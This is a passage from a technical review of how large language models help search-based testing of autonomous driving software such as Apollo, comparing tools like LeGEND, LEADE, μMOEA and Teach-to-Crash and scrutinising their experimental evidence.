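An earlier tool, *LeGEND* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), starts from descriptions of real crashes. The study used 20 official reports of American accidents from 2005 to 2007. In one, a driver tried to overtake by changing lanes and hit the car alongside, which swerved into a third car.

GPT-4 first reduces each report to a sequence of interactions between vehicles. It then converts the sequence into a *logical scenario*, a template that fixes the manoeuvres but leaves a range for each number, such as a speed between 8 and 12 metres per second. LeGEND replaces the most passive vehicle, here the third car, with the ego vehicle. It fills in the template with random numbers to create the first generation, then evolves those scenarios.

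Leaving the exact numbers to random sampling makes sense, because GPT-4 was less reliable with numbers than with manoeuvres. For example, it might place one vehicle 0 to 5 metres along a lane and another 5 to 10 metres along the same lane. Since vehicles have length, they could collide as soon as the simulation starts. LeGEND uses default ranges when the LLM's ranges are invalid. LEADE's listed rules for checking paths cover only direction, heading and speed, so they wouldn't catch this mistake.

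Tang and colleagues gave LeGEND, AV-Fuzzer and random testing 1,400 simulations each on Apollo 7.0.

| Method | Collisions | Types of collision |
|---|---|---|
| LeGEND | 96 | 11 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 297 | 4 |
| Random | 64 | 2 |

AV-Fuzzer found three times as many collisions as LeGEND but far fewer types, partly because it ran on one road with a constant number of vehicles. It can't easily change either, while the accident reports gave LeGEND a variety of both. The researchers also bypassed Apollo's perception module and gave Apollo the exact position of every object, so none of the methods could find a perception failure like the undetected deer.

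The intermediate step was much more useful here than in SLaFE. When GPT-4 converted the reports directly into templates, the search found only 28 collisions of two types. The researchers examined the nine missing types and traced seven to errors in how the vehicles interacted, such as a missing manoeuvre or manoeuvres in the wrong order. Extracting the important events first helps because an accident report is long and contains many irrelevant details, whereas a traffic law is often a single sentence.

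### Do the first tests resemble one another?

Accident reports, like MOSAT's motif patterns, steer the tests towards situations where human drivers have crashed. LeGEND searches only within the ranges in its templates, so with 20 reports it can explore at most 20 basic situations.

An LLM that writes challenging scenarios without a report may have a similar bias. Its training text probably includes many accounts of cars cutting in and pedestrians stepping into the road, but few of mistakes specific to Apollo. For example, an LLM would be unlikely to write a test for one type of violation that LEADE found, in which Apollo assigned the same speed to two vehicles driving one behind the other and wrongly predicted when the second would arrive.

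The example in the prompt can make the problem worse. Tian and colleagues note in the μMOEA paper that LLMs tend to produce outputs that resemble the examples they receive, and LEADE builds its prompt for the first generation around a single example scenario. Neither the LEADE paper nor the μMOEA paper measures how similar the first scenarios are, so we don't know how serious this is in practice.

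Even a moderate preference for one kind of situation would noticeably reduce variety. Suppose there are ten kinds of dangerous situation and the LLM picks one independently for each of six tests. If all ten are equally likely, the six tests cover 4.7 kinds on average. If the LLM has a 70% chance of picking a car cutting in and the other nine kinds are equally likely, the tests cover 2.7 kinds on average.

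At this stage, LEADE does little to preserve unusual scenarios, because its diversity score compares scenarios with earlier violations and there are none yet. Until the first violation, only the road coverage goal favors variety.

One way to get more variety is to give the LLM different material for each test, as SLaFE does with laws and LeGEND with accident reports. Even so, SLaFE's ten laws led to only four types of starting scene.

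Another way is to show the LLM its earlier answers and require a different one. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) does this in a related search, where an LLM evolves computer programs instead of driving tests. The LLM writes the starting programs one at a time. Each time, it sees the earlier programs and must use a fundamentally different algorithm. The prompt rules out minor changes, such as new constants or reordered code, and instructs the LLM to look for information in the problem that the earlier programs don't use. If a program fails, its error message goes into the next request.

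LEVI also keeps initial programs that score badly, as long as they differ from the others. Its archive works like MAP-Elites, so there is time to improve weak programs.

Tanveer removed the varied starting programs in two tasks and ran each version three times. The first task was to order database transactions so that they finish sooner, and the average final score fell from 68.3 to 62.8. The second was to schedule jobs on cheap cloud computers that the provider can withdraw at any time. There the score fell from 50.2 to 42.3, and the search barely improved after its first 100 programs. However, removing the varied starting programs also removed the step that fits the archive's cells to them, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the lack of variety.

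A driving tool could use the same approach by requiring each new test to differ from the earlier ones in its road, the ego vehicle's task or the other vehicles' manoeuvres, not just in speed or starting position. Six requests of 40 seconds each would take four minutes, about as long as ten simulations, though requests for a single test would presumably be faster.

By default, LEVI next creates 20 variants of each of its four starting programs. This step would be harder to justify for a driving tool, because running all 84 programs as driving scenarios would take 32 minutes. Tanveer acknowledges that the method may be less attractive when each evaluation is slow. A driving tool could leave out these variants, because mutation will soon produce others.

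## How does an LLM help a stalled search move on?

A varied first generation delays near-copies but doesn't prevent them, so LEADE and μMOEA call the LLM again when the search stalls. The LLM receives examples of earlier tests and writes new ones that should differ from them. Tian and colleagues call these new tests *differential seeds*. The search then evolves them like any other scenarios.

### An earlier tool for ordinary software

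*CODAMOSA* (Lemieux, Inala and colleagues, 2023) used a similar method to test Python programs. Its search mutates tests and keeps those that raise *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests execute.

One example is a function that increases a version number, such as from 1.2.2 to 1.2.3. The search starts by passing it random text like "a!sUo~AU", which the function rejects immediately, so most of its code never runs. Changing a character produces more text that the function rejects, so coverage stays the same and nothing guides the search towards a valid version number.

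When coverage hasn't risen for more than a set number of rounds, CodaMosa picks a function, favoring poorly covered ones, and prompts Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, to write a test for it. The chance of picking a function is proportional to 1 − c, where c is the share of the function that the tests already cover. Three functions with 90%, 50% and 10% coverage would have chances of 7%, 33% and 60%. Codex receives the source code and the first line of a test, then completes the test. CodaMosa converts the result into its own format so that the search can mutate it.

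In the version-number example, Codex wrote a test with a valid version number. Mutation then tried unusual values for another input, including negative ones that Codex hadn't used. Over 16 runs, the search alone covered 18.4% of this code on average, Codex alone covered 64.5%, and CodaMosa covered 91.8%.

Most programs benefited less. Lemieux and colleagues tested 486 Python modules, and CodaMosa covered significantly more code than the plain search on 173 of them and less on 10. Codex made no clear difference on the other 303. CodaMosa did better than Codex alone on 279 modules and worse on 4.

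Requests to Codex take time, so CodaMosa makes fewer of them when they don't help. If the new tests don't change the population, CodaMosa doubles the number of rounds the search must stall before the next request, for example from 10 to 20 and then to 40.

A driving tool has a harder task than CodaMosa, which can use coverage to identify exactly which function needs a test. There is no such list of Apollo's undiscovered failures, so the tool can only show the LLM the failures already found and ask for different ones.

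### Asking for different scenarios

LEADE calls the LLM when the scenarios it keeps have stayed the same for three generations in a row. With six scenarios per generation at 23 seconds each, three generations take about seven minutes. μMOEA has the same rule, but its paper doesn't give the number of generations.

This rule only detects a complete standstill. Suppose the search replaces a left-turn crash with a version in which the oncoming van sets off slightly earlier. The kept scenarios have changed, so the count starts again. The search could produce variants of the same crash for hours without triggering a call. Comparing each generation with earlier violations would detect this repetition better.

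Once LEADE detects a stall, it sends GPT-4 the scenarios that led to violations, describes them as the desired kind, and asks for substantial alterations. μMOEA also includes scenarios that didn't lead to a violation, which could help the LLM work out which details matter. For example, the ego vehicle might crash when the second of two oncoming vehicles follows closely behind the first, but not when it is 40 metres behind. An LLM could guess that the gap is important and write a test in which a motorcycle closely follows a lorry on another road. The crashes alone would give it less reason to pick out the gap from everything else they have in common.

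LLMs tend to imitate the examples they receive, so Tian and colleagues added a check to μMOEA. It measures how far each new scenario s is from the scenarios in the prompt:

d(s) = (1/r) Σₓ ED(s, x),

where x runs over those scenarios, r is presumably their number, and ED is the distance between two scenarios. If d(s) is too small, μMOEA informs the LLM that the scenario isn't different enough and asks for another. The 2024 version of LEADE has no such check.

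Like μMOEA's diversity score, this check uses an average, so it can accept a duplicate of an existing scenario. Suppose the prompt contains ten scenarios. One new scenario is identical to one of them and 100 metres from each of the other nine, so its average distance is 90 metres. Another is 80 metres from all ten. With a threshold of 85 metres, μMOEA would accept the duplicate and reject the other scenario. Using the distance to the nearest scenario, as DeepJanus does, would reject the duplicate.

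Another problem was GPT-4's limit on prompt length. When the prompt became too long, μMOEA replaced the oldest examples with the latest ones. The LLM could then write a scenario much like an early failure, and the distance check would miss it because it compares new scenarios only with the examples in the prompt. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so this should matter less now.

Tian and colleagues noticed that μMOEA found violations faster after it had discovered the first few types. They believe this happened because the growing number of examples improved the new scenarios. But more examples also give the LLM more to imitate, and imitation would increase the number of violations without adding new types.

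### When the new scenarios are harmless

A scenario can be very different from earlier failures simply because nothing dangerous happens in it. Tian and colleagues therefore gave LEADE a second rule for when three generations pass without a violation. LEADE takes the highest- and lowest-scoring scenarios from each of these generations, six in total. The prompt describes the low-scoring ones as not challenging the ego vehicle, and the high-scoring ones as challenging it, but not enough to cause a violation. It then instructs the LLM to add vehicles or pedestrians, or to make large changes to the existing values. For example, if a van passed two metres from the ego vehicle, the LLM might add a pedestrian on the side the ego vehicle would swerve towards.

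LEADE found one violation per 12 scenarios on average. If violations were independent, the chance of none in 18 scenarios would be (11/12)¹⁸, or about 21%. The second rule can therefore apply through bad luck alone. Violations also tend to cluster, which makes long gaps more common. An unnecessary request takes little time, but it could do more harm if the new scenarios push promising near misses out of the population.

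Adding road users also makes a crash harder to explain, so LEADE replays each violation with one road user removed at a time. If the crash still happens without a certain pedestrian, that pedestrian wasn't essential. The replays require some extra simulations, but the remaining road users give a simpler version of the failure.

### How often does μMOEA call the LLM?

The μMOEA paper's text describes calling the LLM only when the search is stuck, but its pseudocode has no such condition and appears to call the LLM in every generation. LEADE's pseudocode also places the call outside the test for a stall. As written, it would overwrite the evolved scenarios before running them, so it can't match the real program.

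If the LLM writes scenarios in every generation, then μMOEA is closer to an LLM test generator that also runs a genetic algorithm, and its results are weaker evidence about restarting a stalled search. The running times suggest that the text is correct. μMOEA ran an average of 3,756 scenarios in 24 hours. Calling the LLM in every generation of six scenarios would have meant 626 requests, or about seven hours at 40 seconds each. The version without differential seeds should then have had time for many more scenarios, but it ran fewer, about 3,350.

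### What could an LLM add to a random restart?

A search can also escape a local optimum without an LLM, through random restarts like AV-Fuzzer's or repopulation like DeepJanus's. But most random scenarios are harmless, whereas an LLM can be prompted to write scenarios that are both new and dangerous.

An LLM can also change several parts of a scenario together. LEADE found that misjudging the second vehicle, the error behind the left-turn crash in San Francisco, also caused a crash when Apollo drove straight across an intersection and two vehicles came from the side. To get from the first crash to the second, the search has to change the ego vehicle's task and the paths of both other vehicles. LEADE's mutation and crossover can't make this switch because they change only the other road users and the environment, but an LLM can write the whole new scenario at once.

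But Tian and colleagues counted these two crashes as one violation type because they came from the same error. Moving a known failure to another road makes a scenario that is physically far from the original, but a developer may learn little from it. To find a different fault, the LLM has to change the idea behind the test.

It also isn't certain that feedback helps the LLM much. In *MOAE* (2026), an LLM uses feedback to improve software agents for several goals. With the same budget, independent samples generated without feedback from earlier attempts were still competitive for some models and goals. For driving, neither LEADE nor μMOEA has been tested with random scenarios in place of the LLM's new ones.

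### LLM searches get stuck too

An LLM can keep writing tests that look different but share one idea. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, using searches for better molecules, faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs), and small sets of nodes that represent the state of a whole network. They call the idea behind a group of candidates a *principle*. In driving, a principle might be "a vehicle cuts in too closely", while the road, speed and type of vehicle vary between scenarios.

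A run counted as strong evidence of collapse if it met three conditions. Its best result was well below a known better solution, its best candidates relied on very few principles, and it stopped making real progress with at least 30% of its budget left. To measure how many principles a run relied on, Ran and colleagues used

N = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of candidates that use principle i. If 25 of 50 candidates use one principle and 25 use another, N is 2. If 49 use the first and only one uses the second, N is about 1.1.

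Of 161 runs, 55.3% showed strong evidence of collapse and another 23% showed limited evidence. In the molecule searches, each principle was a molecule's central structure. For the four main LLMs, N among the best 50 molecules fell from about 40 to between 1.2 and 2.6. The molecules still looked fairly varied by a standard measure of chemical similarity, so that measure did not reveal how few structures the search was using.

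μMOEA's distance check could miss the same problem, because six cut-ins on six different roads would be far apart in metres. A check based on violation types would be more informative, but someone or something would have to classify every scenario.

Ran and colleagues then tried several ways to add variety to the molecule searches, such as making the LLM's outputs more random, letting it search the web, and using two LLMs together. 53.8% of the 65 runs with these changes still showed strong evidence of collapse. Using two LLMs raised the average best score from 4.03 to 4.17, still below the best known molecule's 4.70.

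They also gave the LLM hints. In the mildest, they warned it that it might have settled on one approach too early and should try a fundamentally different one. This is similar to the requests for different scenarios in LEADE and μMOEA. The other hints named a strategy that experts use, with or without an outline of how to implement it. The table shows the speed of the resulting GPU programs relative to those from matching runs without a hint, so 1.10 means 10% faster.

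| Hint | Given when the search narrowed | Given from the start |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | 1.110 | 1.169 |
| Named strategy | 1.010 | 0.833 |
| Named strategy and outline | 0.986 | 1.067 |

The general warning had the best average in both cases, which is encouraging for searches where the failure isn't known in advance. But it didn't help reliably. It improved 28 of 48 runs and made 12 worse when it came at the start, and improved only 12 of 41 runs when it came after the search had narrowed.

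The choice of LLM also made a large difference. When Ran and colleagues named a promising strategy partway through the molecule searches, the average best score with DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from 4.00 to 4.70, matching that of the best known molecule. Scores with GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 didn't improve.

A search stalls partly because a new approach usually starts out worse than one the search has been refining for a long time. The GPU searches did little further work on approaches whose first program was slow. The experts' approach almost always started out slower than the current best, and it reached expert speed only if the search kept working on it.

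A new driving scenario similarly has to compete with near misses that the search has already refined, so a restart probably works better with a diversity score or a grid like DeepHyperion's.

The collapse rates may not apply to LEADE or μMOEA, which also use genetic operators to create scenarios. Ran and colleagues looked for one excellent solution, whereas a tester wants many different failures. Narrowing wasn't always harmful in their experiments. In two control tasks, searches that narrowed still came close to the best possible result or beat an expert's program.

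### Is more novelty better?

More novelty doesn't necessarily improve an LLM-guided search. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 15 LLMs work on eight tasks, including planning short routes between cities and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each LLM did each task twice, with 30 generations of ten attempts each time, for a total of 72,000 candidates.

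LLMs whose searches beat their previous best more often tended to reach better final results. This frequency explained about twice as much of the variation in results as the LLM's ability to solve the task without a search. The most successful LLMs made frequent small improvements close to good solutions. The novelty of an LLM's candidates did not predict its final result, and it raised the chance of an improvement mainly when the search was already concentrated in a small region.

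Zhang and colleagues also replaced some of a good LLM's candidates with candidates from an LLM that was worse at making small improvements but performed similarly without a search. Results on the route and packing tasks got steadily worse as the share of replacements grew. The effect on improving prompts was weaker and less consistent. The two LLMs may also have differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being able to make small improvements.

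Novelty may still help a stalled driving search, despite these results. Zhang and colleagues measured the best final score, so a second way to reach the same score didn't improve the result, though a tester would value it if it exposed another fault. Their results do suggest that an LLM chosen for its success at optimisation could be a poor choice for restarts, because it may be good mainly at small changes, which mutation already makes with little computation. CodaMosa's division of work seems sensible here, with the LLM providing a new starting point and mutation exploring around it.

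### Giving the LLM more control

Two tools from 2026 give LLMs a larger role in the search. One of them, *EvoDrive* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2026), uses LLM agents to improve the programs that generate scenarios. One agent proposes changes based on a memory of earlier attempts, and critics reject implausible proposals. An evaluator that improves during the search then selects which proposals to simulate. EvoDrive keeps an archive of candidates with different trade-offs between realism and difficulty for the ego vehicle.

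In the simulators MetaDrive and CARLA, EvoDrive improved these trade-offs for several existing generators and produced scenarios useful for training driving systems. Improving a generator can be more efficient than improving one scenario, since the change affects everything the generator produces later. But a bad change can make all the later scenarios alike. The archive doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a mild cut-in and an aggressive one can have different trade-offs but expose the same fault.

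*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) replaces the genetic algorithm with two LLMs. A small one called the Student (GPT-5 nano) writes ten scenarios at a time, and a more capable one called the Teacher (GPT-5 mini) advises it when progress stalls. The scenarios use PAFOT's grid around the ego vehicle. Each scenario has two other vehicles, and the Student picks a square and a speed for each of them in six consecutive ten-second periods. The Teacher might advise the Student to have one vehicle cut in front while the other blocks the ego vehicle's escape.

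Teach-to-Crash detects a stall from the collision rate and average time to collision over the last ten scenarios. The search counts as stalled unless it meets two conditions: the collision rate must reach 90% or rise by at least 2 percentage points, and the average time must fall to 12 seconds or drop by at least 1 second. Both changes are measured from the last time the search met both conditions. For example, if the figures were 80% and 20 seconds then and are 90% and 19.5 seconds now, the search counts as stalled because the time has dropped by only half a second and is still above 12 seconds.

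As a result, the Teacher gives advice much more often than its designers intended. Ghazal and colleagues describe its advice as infrequent, but 78% of the scenarios in one set-up and 90% in the other followed advice from the Teacher.

They tested CARLA's built-in autopilot on one map, at its normal speed and 20% slower. The comparison included PAFOT and ChatScene, an LLM-based tool that assembles scenarios from text descriptions without simulator feedback. Each tool ran ten times at each speed, and the table averages the results over both speeds.

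| Measure | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that ended in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Average time to collision | 18.3 s | 23.7 s | 30.3 s |
| Collisions classed as avoidable | 60.0% | 30.9% | 51.1% |
| Distinct failures per run | 404 | 246 | 244 |
| Average difference between scenarios (0 to 1) | 0.547 | 0.338 | 0.522 |

A collision counted as avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had at least five metres of room to the side or enough room to stop. This test is only a rough guide, and the result for Teach-to-Crash varied from 40% at normal speed to 80% at the lower speed.

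PAFOT produced 179 collisions per hour of simulated driving, compared with 136 for Teach-to-Crash. But at the lower speed, PAFOT's collisions took 25 seconds on average, which allows at most 144 per hour, and the paper reports 197. One of these figures must have been measured differently from how the paper defines it.

The results also don't show that the Teacher helped. At normal speed, scenarios that followed its advice accounted for 77% of the collisions but also 78% of all scenarios. They ended in a collision slightly less often than the Student's unaided scenarios, 90.8% compared with 92.6%. The lower rate isn't evidence that the advice was harmful, because the Teacher steps in when the search is going badly. A fair test would run the Student for the full budget without a Teacher.

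The count of distinct failures is weak evidence of variety, because two collisions count as distinct if even one of the 12 entries in their scenarios differs. Each scenario has one entry for each vehicle in each period, consisting of a square and a speed rounded down to a multiple of 10 miles per hour. Teach-to-Crash had about 408 collisions per run, and almost all of them counted as distinct. Its average difference of 0.547 corresponds to two scenarios that share seven or eight of their 12 entries. A run with 404 distinct failures could therefore have found many separate problems with the autopilot or only a few.

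## How much of the improvement comes from the LLM?

In the main experiment on μMOEA, most of the LLM's benefit came from the tests it wrote during the search rather than at the start. With these tests, called differential seeds, the search found violations twice as often and reached ten violation types instead of six. But nobody has run the same search with random new tests in place of the LLM's, so some of the benefit may come from adding new tests of any kind.

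### The experiment on Apollo

Tian and colleagues ran μMOEA with GPT-4 against Apollo 7.0 on a simulated map of San Francisco, with all of Apollo's modules active. Each run lasted 24 hours, and they repeated every experiment five times. They sorted the violations into types by tracing each one to a driving error. For comparison, they ran MOSAT, which uses NSGA-II without an LLM, on the same road with the same population size. They also ran two reduced versions of μMOEA, one with random starting tests and one without differential seeds from the LLM.

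The table gives averages per run. The hit rate is the share of scenarios that produced a violation.

| Method | Scenarios | Violations (lowest to highest run) | Hit rate | Types | First violation | Last new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μMOEA | 3,756 | 313 (292–355) | 8.3% | 10 | 11 min | 14 h |
| μMOEA, random starting tests | 3,922 | 308 (289–315) | 7.9% | 10 | 39 min | 15 h |
| μMOEA, no differential seeds | 3,352 | 138 (121–150) | 4.1% | 6 | 17 min | 22 h |
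| MOSAT | 3,541 | 57 (49–61) | 1.6% | 6 | 16 min | 18 h |

μMOEA's ten types include all six of MOSAT's. Tian also led the work on MOSAT, so the team presumably knew how to set it up properly.

The LEADE paper also reports that AV-Fuzzer found 12 violations of three types in 1,572 scenarios. The count is low partly because AV-Fuzzer needed about 55 seconds per scenario, more than twice as long as the others, but its hit rate of 0.8% is also only half of MOSAT's.

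### What each part contributes

μMOEA's hit rate is 5.2 times MOSAT's, and the version without differential seeds lies between the two. That version beats MOSAT by a factor of 2.6, and adding the seeds gives another factor of 2.0.

The factor of 2.6 isn't due to the LLM alone, because this version has adaptive rules for crossover and mutation as well as LLM-written starting tests, and it differs from MOSAT in other ways too. In the complete method, LLM-written starting tests raised the hit rate by a factor of only 1.06. If their effect is just as small without the seeds, the adaptive rules and the other differences from MOSAT account for a factor of about 2.4, which is more than the seeds account for. But good starting tests could matter more in a search that gets no help later.

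The seeds look more important when we count violations than when we compare factors. μMOEA finds 256 more violations than MOSAT, and 175 of these appear only after the seeds are added, while the other 81 appear without them. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the seeds double a number that other changes have already raised.

μMOEA found four more types of violation than MOSAT when it used the seeds. Without them, it found no more types than MOSAT, although it found 138 violations to MOSAT's 57. The LLM's starting tests and the adaptive rules therefore seem mainly to have helped the search find more failures of the kinds MOSAT could already find.

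Some of that gain may come from finding more violations, since a search that finds 313 violations has more chances to find a rare type than one that finds 138. At its average pace, μMOEA would have reached its 138th violation after 10.6 hours, more than three hours before it found its last new type. Comparing the number of types after equal numbers of violations would remove this advantage. Tian and colleagues plot both counts over time but don't make that comparison.

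The version without seeds was also still finding new types near the end. It found its sixth after 22 hours and might have found a seventh on a second day. μMOEA ran roughly 1,600 scenarios in its last ten hours and found 130 violations, none of a new type. Ten types may be close to the most that this kind of scenario can reveal on that road.

Tian and colleagues also measured how far apart the violation types were, using the average distance between road users' paths. It was 81.1 metres for the complete method and 69.7 metres with random starting tests, so the LLM's first tests may add some variety even when the number of types stays the same. They don't report the distance for the version without differential seeds, where a drop would have been most informative.

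### How solid is the effect of the starting tests?

With starting tests written by the LLM, the search found its first violation after an average of 11 minutes instead of 39, but averages over five runs are unreliable for waiting times. In the comparison with MOSAT, runs of μMOEA took from 1 to 12 minutes to find a violation, and runs of MOSAT took from 2 to 28. If violations turn up at random at a constant rate, the average times of two equally fast methods would differ by a factor of 3.5 or more in about 6% of such five-run comparisons. The LLM's tests probably do speed up the search, but the size of the speedup is uncertain.

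The other rows of the table add to the doubt. μMOEA and the version without seeds both start with LLM-written tests, yet they took 11 and 17 minutes respectively. μMOEA adds differential seeds only after the search stalls, so the seeds had little time to cause that difference. μMOEA also averaged 11 minutes in the test of its parts but 7 in the comparison with MOSAT. MOSAT, which starts from random tests, needed only 16 minutes, about the same as μMOEA without seeds.

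The evidence for differential seeds is much stronger. The worst run with seeds found 292 violations and the best run without them found 150, so the two sets of runs don't overlap. If both methods were equally good, the chance of seeing no overlap in ten runs would be 2 in 252, or 0.8%. Tian and colleagues report no significance tests, but the ranges they give for violations are enough to calculate this probability. They give no ranges for the number of types.

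### Comparisons nobody has run

μMOEA combines LLM-written starting tests, adaptive variation and differential seeds. Turning each of these on or off gives eight versions, of which Tian and colleagues ran three. Adaptive variation was on in all of them. Running all eight versions ten times each would take 80 days of computing, or eight days on ten machines, which is affordable for a research group but not trivial.

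Even those eight versions wouldn't show whether the search needs an LLM. Testing that requires another version of μMOEA that replaces only the differential seeds with random scenarios, adding the same number at the same moments. If this version also found ten types, the benefit would come from interrupting a stalled search, whereas if it found six, the benefit would come from the LLM's choice of scenarios.

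Random scenarios are a weak baseline because most of them are harmless. *Causal-Fuzzer*, the tool in *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), would be a stronger one. After each run, it estimates how much each of the other vehicles affected the ego vehicle's actions and the violation, then mutates the vehicles with the largest effect more often. It also compares the pattern of causes in each new run with those in earlier runs, and keeps scenarios whose patterns are different enough. Like the differential seeds, it is meant to produce scenarios that are both new and dangerous, but it doesn't use an LLM.

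The opposite test would drop the evolutionary algorithm and have the LLM write every scenario. GPT-4 took 40 seconds to write six scenarios, so a day would have been enough to write and run roughly 2,900. *EvoGPT* (2025) makes this comparison for ordinary software, with a tool that generates unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. Tests from the LLM alone executed 83.4% of the lines of code and caught 80.1% of deliberately planted bugs. Adding a standard evolutionary algorithm raised these figures only to 84.9% and 80.8%. The complete tool, which also varies the LLM's prompts and the randomness of its outputs, reached about 92% and 87%. In that study, most of the improvement required more varied tests from the LLM.

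An LLM alone probably does less well on Apollo, though nobody has measured this. The LLM can read a small program and work out which input reaches a certain line, but it can't predict from a road and a list of speeds when Apollo will misjudge a gap.

Tian and colleagues also used only one LLM, GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Current models are far more capable, so the experiment is a poor guide to what an LLM could add now. A stronger model might write better differential seeds, or it might settle on one idea just as quickly. The hints in Ran and colleagues' molecule searches helped one LLM but not two others, so replacing GPT-4 could change the outcome in either direction.

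They tested only Apollo, on one road. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has a broader experiment, which covers Apollo and a second driving system, FrenetiX, on six road networks, with ten repetitions, tests of statistical significance and effect size, and public code. Even ten repetitions are a compromise, as *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports stopping at ten because 30 would have taken too much time and money.

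### One experiment in two papers

The papers on LEADE and μMOEA report identical numbers of scenarios and violations. Two different randomised searches would practically never produce the same counts over five runs of a day each, so the papers most likely describe one experiment and should count as one piece of evidence that LLMs help. The μMOEA paper doesn't cite LEADE, so a reader who finds both could easily count the result twice.

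The papers describe the search differently. Only LEADE has road coverage as a third goal, and the papers give different rules for how likely a scenario is to undergo crossover or mutation.

Even the two versions of the μMOEA paper disagree about the mutation rule. The preprint divides by the gap between average and lowest fitness. The version that Tian and colleagues published in April 2025, at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), has

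PM = min{k₂ (f_max − f) / (f_max − f_mean), k₄},

which divides by the gap between highest and average fitness. With k₂ = 0.6, every scenario of below-average fitness now gets a PM above 0.6. Under the preprint's rule, it could get less. In the earlier example of three near-copies and one unrelated scenario, the unrelated scenario's PM rises from 0.81 to 1. The results are the same in both versions, so it is unclear which rule produced them. The published version also prints the mutation formula where the crossover formula should be. Other researchers would need the original code to rebuild the method exactly.

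MOSAT's average time to the first violation also differs between papers. It is 46 minutes in the LEADE paper, but 16 in the μMOEA paper and the AAAI version. MOSAT's slowest run in the AAAI version took 28 minutes, so the average of those five runs can't be 46. Either a misprinted digit or a separate set of runs would explain the difference.

This discrepancy affects what the experiment shows about starting tests. If MOSAT took 46 minutes, both searches with random starts (39 and 46 minutes) were clearly slower than both with LLM-written starts (11 and 17). If it took 16, that pattern disappears, because MOSAT was about as fast as one of the searches with LLM-written starts.

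A later version of LEADE describes a substantially different tool. It starts from videos of ordinary traffic that a human driver handled safely. GPT-4 turns each video into a scenario, and the search changes positions and speeds while keeping every road user's behaviour the same as in the video. The main score is now how far Apollo's sequence of actions departs from the human driver's, rather than closeness to a crash. If the human slowed down, waited and turned, and Apollo did the same without waiting, the sequences differ by one action. When the tool finds a violation, a second search varies the other road users' paths to check whether Apollo also fails in other versions of the situation.

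In this version the LLM writes the scenarios before the search, and the search itself uses mutation, so the results can't show whether differential seeds help. They show what the search adds to LLM-written scenarios, because the experiment includes a variant that picks positions and speeds at random within each situation. The search and the random variant each generated ten scenarios from each of 100 videos, and the researchers repeated this five times. On average, the search found 143 violations (the text gives 167 in one place) and the random variant found 79. The search found ten types of violation, including the left-turn crash in San Francisco, and the random variant found five or six (the table and the text disagree).

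The random variant's hit rate of 7.9% is close to μMOEA's 8.3%, but the two experiments define violations differently, so the methods aren't necessarily equally good. Still, random numbers inside a well-chosen situation can evidently produce many violations, which makes comparing μMOEA with a random variant seem more worthwhile.

The same work compares the LLM with CRISCO, a tool that builds scenarios from hundreds of hand-written constraints. The table shows how often the finished scenario matched the situation in the video.

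| Method | Straight road | Intersection | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, guided step by step | 95.5% | 91.4% | 90% |
| Hand-written constraints | 93.3% | 85.7% | 75% |
| LLM, one direct request | 57.8% | 31.4% | 30% |

A single request to GPT-4 did far worse than the constraints, but with careful guidance GPT-4 did slightly better than them on straight roads and clearly better at T-junctions. Its more practical advantage is that nobody has to write the constraints.

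### Do other experiments agree?

No independent group seems to have repeated the μMOEA experiment. The nearest substitute is the same baselines' results elsewhere, which varied a great deal. The table shows how many violation types each baseline found in Apollo.

| Experiment | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's original paper | 5 | 11 |
| Tang and colleagues, with LeGEND | 4 | not tested |
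| Tian and colleagues, with LEADE and μMOEA | 3 | 6 |
| Chen and colleagues, on straight roads | 6 | 10 |

Both tools had their worst result in the experiment with LEADE and μMOEA. In the 2022 *MOSAT* paper, MOSAT found 11 types of violation, one more than μMOEA found three years later. This doesn't show that MOSAT is better, because the papers used different roads and sorted violations differently. The original MOSAT also ran several searches in parallel and took scenarios from each in turn, to test Apollo over a long continuous drive.

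Hit rates vary even more. AV-Fuzzer caused a collision in 21% of its scenarios in Tang and colleagues' experiment, which also used Apollo 7.0, and a violation in 0.8% in Tian and colleagues' experiment. That difference of nearly 30 times is striking, even though Tang and colleagues bypassed Apollo's perception module and used one road for AV-Fuzzer. Any claim that an LLM makes a search several times better therefore depends heavily on how well the baseline happened to perform in that experiment.

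Chen and colleagues improved on these baselines by a similar margin without an LLM. Their search first scores scenarios by the number of *conflicts* rather than by closeness. A conflict is a case in which the ego vehicle and another vehicle reach the same place within a short time of each other. A scenario with five conflicts ranks above one with two, even if the vehicles come closer to colliding in the second. After several generations, the tool takes the scenario with the most conflicts and mutates it to turn the conflicts into collisions.

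On straight roads, this search found two more types than MOSAT. When not restricted to straight roads, it found 14, while LeGEND, whose templates come from an LLM, found 11. Chen and colleagues' tool even kept AV-Fuzzer's random restart, so no LLM helped it escape a stall. They didn't test LEADE or μMOEA, and like almost everyone in this field, they evaluated their own tool. Still, a better score seems able to add as much variety as an LLM does, and a tool could use both.

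Researchers do replicate evaluations in search-based testing. Nejati and colleagues repeated an evaluation of NSGAII-DT, which adds a decision tree to NSGA-II, with a different driver-assistance system and different researchers from the original study. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeats the evaluation of MORLOT, a tool that uses reinforcement learning to find violations.

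The MORLOT replication found a problem with the random baseline. A setting in the original code, at first undocumented, determines whether the baseline detects violations using the simulator's own collision and lane-crossing sensors or only the distances between objects. The baseline was supposed to use the sensors, but the code defaulted to distances, so the replicators had to run random testing both ways to make a fair comparison. A similar setting could change MOSAT's results too, and only someone with the code could find it.

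### The winner can depend on the budget

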